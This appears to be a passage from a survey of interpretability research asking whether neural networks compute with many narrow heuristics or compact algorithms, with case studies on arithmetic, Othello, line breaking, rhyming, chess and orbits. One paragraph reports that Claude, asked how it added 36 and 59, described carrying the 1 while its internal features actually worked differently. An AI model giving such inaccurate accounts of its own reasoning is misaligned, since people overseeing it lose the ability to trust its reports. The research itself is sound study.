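Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the heuristics over time. They examined Pythia 6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest stage at which it did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the last step, 143,000.

The final heuristics accumulated gradually during training. At each stage, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to performance. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism. Induction heads, by contrast, appear abruptly. Under the quantization model, arithmetic would consist of many small quanta instead of one.

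Pythia 6.9B is a poor model for this purpose, however, because even at the end of training it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It scored 75% on division, but the researchers counted only the whole-number part of each quotient, so the answer to half the division questions was 0. These results leave open whether a model that becomes good at arithmetic replaces some of its heuristics later in training.

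Nikankin and colleagues also caution that people defined the kinds of heuristic by looking for patterns they could recognise. Neurons that matched none of these kinds may follow rules nobody has thought of, and neurons that did match may have a different role in the network from the one they were labelled with.

They also caution that the heuristics may partly result from how the text is divided into tokens. Column addition works on one digit at a time, but these models receive "226" as a single token. A model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to column addition.

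### Local rules in a board game

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal moves. Its training data did not include the state of the board, but a linear classifier can read the state of each square from the model's activations, and editing that state in the activations changes which moves the model predicts are legal.

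Researchers who examined the model in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a few squares. One such rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the model's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the opponent. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the estimate. Across many games, the estimates for individual squares rose and fell from layer to layer, as one would expect if imperfect rules conflicted with each other.

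They also looked at how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs each make a particular move legal. In three of the later layers, neurons dedicated to single moves detected about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Removing one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by about 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by about 15%, so these neurons make legal moves less likely. The researchers suspect that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

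The study was an interim report, and the researchers could not exclude the possibility that the model uses a compact algorithm alongside the rules. The model is also very large for such a simple game, so it has room for rules that a smaller model could not fit.

Local rules may be close to the best that OthelloGPT's architecture allows, though. A person follows the game by updating the board after each move, but a transformer finishes its estimate of the board only in its later layers. The early layers at the next move can't use that estimate, so the model has to reconstruct the position largely from the list of moves every time. Its local rules sometimes fail, and about one in 10,000 of its top choices is illegal, whereas a simple program for the game would never choose an illegal move.

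Nikankin and colleagues regard arithmetic as the more surprising case because local rules can be enough to predict legal moves, while no single heuristic is likely to work for every sum. All 1,036 arrangements follow from one short rule about trapped lines, applied to different squares, directions and lengths. A network with a detector for each case behaves as if it applied the rule, even if it doesn't represent the rule anywhere.

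### Comparing quantities with units

Sasaki and colleagues looked for heuristics in newer models: five base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and two versions trained to follow instructions. The models had to answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?", using metric units, imperial units or a mixture. The correct answer depends on the sign of

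$$M = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of their units. With logarithms to base 10, the first bracket is 1.96 for 110 cm and 1.2 m and the second is −2. Their sum is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger.

All the models were less accurate when $M$ was close to zero. A model that converted both quantities to the same unit slightly imprecisely would also be less accurate there, so the researchers tested which cues best predict a model's preferences. They measured preference as the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers, fitted linear models to 20,000 examples, and tested them on 5,000 others. The table shows how much of the variance in preference each set of cues explained for Qwen3 4B on metric lengths. Near ties are pairs with $M$ between −0.2 and 0.2, where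 the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Cues | All pairs | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Rough sizes of the two differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Exact sizes of the two differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact value of $M$ | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The coarse cues did best, and the pattern was similar in the other models and units. But the lowest figures for near ties exaggerate the contrast, because the linear models had to fit the whole range of $M$, which made their slope too shallow to predict much when $M$ is tiny. A language model that compared quantities perfectly, with equal confidence each time, would also have a score near zero in the bottom right of the table.

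The 0.763 is better evidence for heuristics. When two nearly equal quantities have different units, the larger number always goes with the smaller unit, so knowing which number is larger barely helps identify the larger quantity. Yet it predicts the language model's preference well, so the model must often favour the larger number or the larger unit regardless of the right answer. However, some of the 0.763 comes from pairs with the same unit, where the larger number is always correct.

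The researchers also tried to change the answers by editing the models' activations. They trained a method to find the parts of the activations that correspond to the number difference and the unit difference, then replaced each part with its value from a different prompt. In Qwen3 4B, the answer matched the new combination in 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. The method worked less well when they looked for the two quantities on a common scale.

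This suggests that the model compares numbers and units separately before combining them. It doesn't show that the comparison is coarse, because the researchers calculated the expected answer by adding the two exact differences, which gives $M$, the correct rule. The evidence for coarse cues therefore comes mainly from the linear models. Sasaki and colleagues warn that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism and that linear models can miss interactions between cues.

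Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly into groups of three, but both showed the same pattern, which slightly eases the worry about tokens. The results apply only to models that answer immediately. A Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly, though for very unequal pairs it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was far larger.

### Could everything be a heuristic?

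The strongest version of this view is the heuristics hypothesis, proposed in 2024, that a network has only heuristics and needs nothing else. A heuristic here is any simple, local function that the network learned from its training data, such as a logical test or a fact lookup. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Even planning would consist of heuristics working together, and larger models would be more capable mainly because they have more heuristics and combine them better. The hypothesis is similar to the quantization model, with heuristics in place of quanta.

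Critics object that the hypothesis makes no testable predictions, because enough simple functions can be combined to perform any computation, including a perfect algorithm for addition. Understanding each function also might not help anyone understand the whole network, just as knowing how a logic gate works doesn't explain a computer made of billions of them.

The researcher who proposed the hypothesis accepts that some versions of it are unfalsifiable, but says it includes the testable claim that people will be able to understand networks once they have divided them into heuristics. Explaining one prediction should require only a limited number of heuristics, and automated tools can help describe them. On this view, researchers should also spend less effort on finding a network's true features and more on the rules that connect them.

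One critic answered that this claim doesn't follow from such a loose definition and suggested adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones or to pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Researchers could then test the hypothesis by looking for a network that breaks these limits. The proposer agreed that limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to do more experiments first, and conceded that the hypothesis had made few concrete predictions so far. The existing evidence may also be biased in its favour, because simple rules are what researchers can most easily recognise in a network.

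The same discussion included a case that the two sides found hard to settle. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was best at decoding messages in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, because that code is common on the internet. But it was also better at small shifts than at large ones. One participant took this as a sign of a general procedure that makes more errors the more steps it takes. The proposer suggested that the model might instead have separate heuristics for turning "a" into "b", "b" into "c" and so on, with a limited ability to chain them. Both explanations predict the same errors, but the second also predicts that researchers will find separate components for individual letters inside the model.

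## The view that networks learn compact algorithms

Each narrow rule takes up parameters and covers only some cases. A network with a single procedure that covered every case could need fewer parameters and would also be right on inputs that never appeared in training. The best evidence that networks find such procedures comes from small models trained on a single task, where researchers can check every weight. In larger networks, the evidence comes from a handful of behaviours, such as adding numbers, breaking lines of text, choosing rhymes and playing chess.

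### Adding numbers on a clock face

In modular addition, totals wrap around at a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out its method from its weights. The network had a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

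The network turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. Here $p$ is the modulus, and $k$, the frequency, is the number of times the sequence from 0 to $p$ goes round the circle. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles. It holds only the cosines and sines of those angles, so it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
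$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The attention heads and neurons do this step. The output matrix then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

One example is 5 + 4 modulo 7, with $k = 1$. Consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222, and the second gives a sine of 0.975. The angle with these values is 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer because 9 − 7 = 2. The table shows the scores for this frequency, for $k = 2$, and for both together.

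| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the lead of the right answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, neighbouring points on a circle are about 3 degrees apart, so with one frequency the closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies, and answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

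The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only ten directions in the neurons' activations (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss halved. When they removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing. If a collection of narrow rules had also been helping, keeping only the ten directions should have raised the loss.

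### From memorising to the general method

The network did not start with this method. It soon got all its training sums right but failed on most others. Its accuracy on unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

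Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers and the frequencies played no part. From then until epoch 9,400, the loss on training sums and on unseen sums hardly changed. But removing the five frequencies hurt performance on the training sums more and more, so the network was gradually coming to rely on the trigonometric method. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers, and the loss on unseen sums suddenly fell.

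The algorithm was therefore largely in place before the sudden improvement, so a sudden drop in loss doesn't show that the mechanism behind it formed suddenly. The network had a partly built skill for thousands of epochs, which the quantization model doesn't allow for.

Weight decay favours the general method because a memorised table needs more weight for every sum it covers, while the trigonometric circuit handles all sums with the same weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) makes the working assumption that only these two families of circuit matter for the loss on this task. Networks without weight decay or some other restraint on their weights did not grok. When the training set was large enough, the loss fell on seen and unseen sums together, without the delay. Language models see most of their text only once, so they could learn algorithms without a visible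 grokking phase.

### Several algorithms for one task

A small change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock. Another network had fixed attention weights, which made it hard to multiply its two inputs, and it learned to average them instead.

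The averaging method also works on a 12-hour dial. To add 8 and 6, start with their positions, 240 and 180 degrees. The point halfway between them lies at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2, and 2 is the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method, because the halfway points lie inside the circle and the answer depends on which slice they fall in.

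The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the dial, although the two sums have different answers. The network got round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle was not opposite on the others. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. Combining circles in this way is much like using a bag of heuristics, except that one short formula describes all the circles' votes.

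A compact algorithm can also be hard to recognise. In networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number, earlier researchers found every frequency in use, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had the numbers in the wrong order, and lists them instead as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list. The numbers 4 and 5 are in the fourth and fifth positions, and 4 + 5 = 9, which wraps round at 6 to give 3. The third number is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 is 6 modulo 7. With the numbers in this order, a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 shows a few clear frequencies, which means that it multiplies by adding positions on a clock. Failing to find a compact algorithm is therefore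 weak evidence that a network doesn't have one.

### Language models and the number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add using a version of the clock algorithm, though nobody trained them specifically to add. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues also used GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B in their study of arithmetic heuristics.

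In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, a model represents a number $a$ by its position along a straight line and its positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The activation is then approximately a fixed matrix multiplied by nine quantities:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line and one circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The researchers call the version with four circles a generalised helix.

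In 47 + 38, the two numbers are at 252 and 288 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10. These angles total 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the numbers are at 169.2 and 136.8 degrees. These total 306 degrees, the position of both 85 and 185, so the model would need the straight line to tell the two apart. The last digit is easier to read on the first circle, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, than on the second, where they are only 3.6 degrees apart.

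To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Patching in only the values given by the helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The increase was 6.13 with a general-purpose nine-number summary chosen to preserve as much variance as possible, and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's success isn't just due to its flexibility.

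The helix does less well outside addition. It recovered 95% of the effect when GPT-J subtracted 23 from a number, but only 66% when the model multiplied by 1.5, and the general-purpose summary did better on multiplication, division and a simple equation. The model probably uses other structure in its representation of numbers for these tasks.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. When the researchers set all but about 1% of the neurons to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with values from a formula based on the helix, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

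The rotation is the weakest part of the account. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model represents the two numbers as helices and then produces a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step in between. They suppose that the model uses the trigonometric identities, though the same layers could produce the helix for the sum in another way, possibly with many narrow rules. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and the researchers accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

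### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width, one of the tasks that Michaud and colleagues had found by clustering. The input doesn't include token lengths. The model has to count the characters since the last break, infer the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current one has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to break the line first.

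The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a shape in activation space along which a network represents a continuous quantity. Placing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require some very long vectors, and giving each count its own dimension would require 150 of them. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length, but it causes some interference between distant counts.

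The line width has its own curve. An attention head can rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The similarity between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it, where 1 means identical directions. If the count and the width were plain numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where the two are nearly equal.

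This single rotation works for any line width, so it meets the definition of a compact algorithm. But one head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time.

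Ablating the directions that carry the count had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with a different one changed whether the model broke the line.

In the most persuasive test, Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to predict a mistake. The heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of changes to computer code they attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the length of the lines, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers also tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect on the prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly symbols from code, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break. This is stronger evidence than the harm done by ablation, which almost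 any theory of how the model counts would predict, because few theories would predict this particular error.

This algorithm makes a precise comparison, but the character counts it compares are only approximate. Heads in the first layer estimate the position from the number of tokens since the last break, assuming about four characters per token, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call this a heuristic estimate. Later heads refine it, but classifiers trained to read the count after the first two layers were still typically off by about five characters.

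A model can perform well without a neat curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes two ways of fine-tuning a model to break lines. Training directly on line breaks left an average error of 4.6 characters, while training the model's count to follow an ideal helix left an error of 7.3. The first version was more accurate even though its curve was less regular. Over counts from 20 to 300, the ideal helix explained only 19% of the variance in the first version, compared with 34% in the second.

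### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and other possible rhymes were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic reports that the researchers had expected Claude to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

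Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted the features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The features also affected the earlier words in the line, for example by promoting "like a", which leads naturally to "rabbit".

Evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and more easily in the larger ones. But activation patching showed that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 used this information from the line break, while the others apparently did not.

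*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a future word affects both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, as when a representation of "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, models often chose a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. By this standard, the influence on "like a" is better evidence of planning in Claude than the early choice of "rabbit".

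### Looking ahead in chess

Chess makes planning easier to study because the best sequence of moves is often known. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in one forward pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for each square.

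In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original run. Patching the target square of the third move (h4 in this puzzle) in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's target and the square they had changed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

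They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

The experiments used a version of Leela that sees only the current position, whereas the original also receives past positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a later study of the same version, reports that this version plays as well as the original. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior: Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) reports a more awkward result for this view. A network that has a look-ahead mechanism may still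 choose its move for other reasons.

### The selection objection

These studies examined cases where a clean algorithm was likely to be found, as several of the researchers point out. Nanda and colleagues note that they studied a simple task with a single circuit, while larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues ask whether networks that rediscover familiar algorithms are "the exception or the rule". Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms.

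The chess study used a highly selected set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000, discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The results were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

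This kind of selection is reasonable for showing that networks can learn algorithms, but it gives no estimate of how much of a network's computation is algorithmic. Addition has a short general solution, so a network can find it, but nobody knows a short procedure for predicting the next word of a conversation or a news report, and there may not be one.

The objection is weaker for line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues chose that task because it is common in training text and models do it well, not because they knew of a neat solution. Beckmann and Queloz defend a more modest position, in which compact circuits coexist with memorised text and heuristics in the same model, and the useful question is which of them handles a given task. The case studies so far show only that models use compact algorithms for some tasks, not how common this is. To estimate that, researchers would need to choose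 tasks without regard to how neat the mechanism is likely to be. They could draw groups of predictions at random from a list like Michaud and colleagues' 400 clusters and try to explain each one.

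## How to tell heuristics from algorithms

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a compact algorithm, even for addition, so they can't count the compact algorithms in a random sample of tasks. Nikankin and colleagues call a language model's method of adding a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call it rotation on a helix, but their measurements are largely compatible. For example, a neuron that fires when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 follows a remainder rule, but it also produces a signal that repeats every five numbers. Similarly, a neuron that fires for sums between 150 and 180 follows a range rule, but it also contributes to a signal that changes slowly with the size of the sum. The researchers disagree about whether the sum of many such signals is one algorithm or many rules.

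One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B could serve as an example of either a heuristic or part of an algorithm. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using questions such as what time it will be six hours after 15:00. One set of its input weights responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron multiplies the two responses. Taken alone, it is a rule for one of the 25 possible pairs of remainders. But all the period-5 neurons write to the same plane in the residual stream, and their outputs add up to a vector whose angle gives the remainder of the sum.

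### Claude's two paths to a sum

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer.

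The last-digit path is a memorised table with up to 100 entries, one for each pair of digits. Schoolchildren memorise the same table, but they also learn to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15 into the tens column. Claude instead gets the tens digit from the rough estimate.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. But the same features as before had produced the 95. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to describe addition from text in which people describe it, and learning to add by a separate process. Anthropic notes that there are limits to what anyone can learn about a model by talking to it.

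Claude's method for adding two-digit numbers looks like an algorithm because it is a short procedure that covers every sum, but it also looks like a bag of heuristics because it consists of features that each cover a few cases. The choice of label matters only if the two lead to different predictions, which they might in three ways. If the method is a compact algorithm, it should keep working outside the range of the training examples, changing an intermediate result should change every answer that depends on it, and a description of the mechanism should be much shorter than a table of all the cases.

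### Performance outside the training range

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial language model was trained on, so they have a hard time testing it outside its training range. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by simulating the training data for a transformer. They used the positions of planets orbiting suns, recorded every week or every six months. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions.

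The simulation used Newton's laws, in which the force between a sun of mass $m_1$ and a planet of mass $m_2$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them. If the model also relied on force, it should be able to learn to output the force from few examples. The researchers therefore trained it further on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the force poorly at the other positions. A much simpler method did well with the same amount of information. It had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each prediction on the two most similar known cases.

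They then trained the model on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and did not depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same search to predictions based on the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had learned heuristics for particular tasks.

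The strange formulas aren't necessarily the model's own rules, since this kind of search returns some formula even for noisy predictions. The experiment also measured how the model learned a new task, not how it had predicted the orbits. A planet's orbit is an ellipse, as Kepler showed before Newton was born, so a network could predict it without using force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of both methods in transformers trained on a simpler version of the task. The deciding factor was how many past positions the network could see. When it could see 100, a linear readout of its activations recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could see only two, the readout recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The physics suggests why. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position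 is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{now}} - \mathbf{r}_{\text{previous}} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees two positions has everything on the right-hand side except $\mathbf{a}$, so it has to work out the force. One that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse instead, and the networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions.

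A network that fits an ellipse is also using a compact algorithm, but it could still fail a test for force. Vafa and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that their model had not learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned only heuristics. The linear readouts show that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained an Othello model to report the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. Pre-training had optimized the model only to predict moves, which did little to make it keep track of other differences between boards.

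On other tasks, a network is less likely to have learned an alternative algorithm. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) tested several versions of parity, an odd-or-even task, and reports that models trained or fine-tuned on examples scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on strings of length 100, where guessing would score 50%. A single line of code can compute parity, so these scores suggest that a network doesn't necessarily find a short rule even when one exists.

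### Changing one internal value

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It doesn't move six places round a circle, even though language models represent the months on one.

They showed this with activation patching. They located the part of the layer 18 activations that holds the sum, and copied it from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months. The model then tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. This worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. It also worked for weekdays and hours, with an accuracy of at least 40%. When they copied the sum from the August question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because questions about months never need the hundreds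 digit. If both answers count as successes, the method worked in over 60% of cases.

If the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of question, swapping their contents should not work so well. The shared sum also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June.

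Most of this layer's contribution to addition comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86%. Each of the 28 has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Disabling just the two with a period of 2 shifted probability from the correct sum to neighbouring numbers, for example from an even sum to the odd numbers beside it. A bag of heuristics would respond the same way, because removing support for even numbers would reduce their advantage over odd ones.

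The account has gaps. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how 14 becomes February, and that step could be a lookup table. To change the sum by moving the activations along the circles, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

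*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) presents similar evidence but describes the neurons as heuristic. The paper tested three Llama models on arithmetic written as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats and usually followed the same kinds of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected most of the mistakes, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

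This correction may not show that the neurons compute the answer, because copying their activations may have supplied the finished answer. The neurons came from layer 16 onwards, where a linear classifier can already decode the answer, and both runs used the same two numbers. Still, a heuristic that works in every format is more general than the word "heuristic" suggests.

Claude's last-digit features are also active outside explicit sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A single table entry can therefore affect many kinds of answer. Interventions can show that a model reuses one mechanism in many places,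 but not whether that mechanism is an algorithm or a table.

Rewording a question can give evidence that a model doesn't compute a shared intermediate result. If a model first converted two lengths to a common scale, it should do equally well with "m" and "meter", but Sasaki and colleagues found that accuracy varied with how they wrote the unit.

### The length of the explanation

We can roughly compare the length of a full table of answers with that of a list of rules. There are 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, and writing down each answer takes about 10 bits, so the table takes about 900,000 bits. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for addition has 3,200 neurons in the later layers. Describing a range neuron takes about 25 bits, which specify the kind of rule, whether it applies to the first number, the second or the result, and the two ends of the range. If the other kinds of rule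 take no more than that, the whole list takes about 80,000 bits, less than a tenth of the table.

For the small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, the table of answers takes about 90,000 bits. The explanation consists of five frequencies, which take about 30 bits, and a short formula. By this measure, the algorithm is far more compact than the list of rules, which is still much more compact than memorisation.

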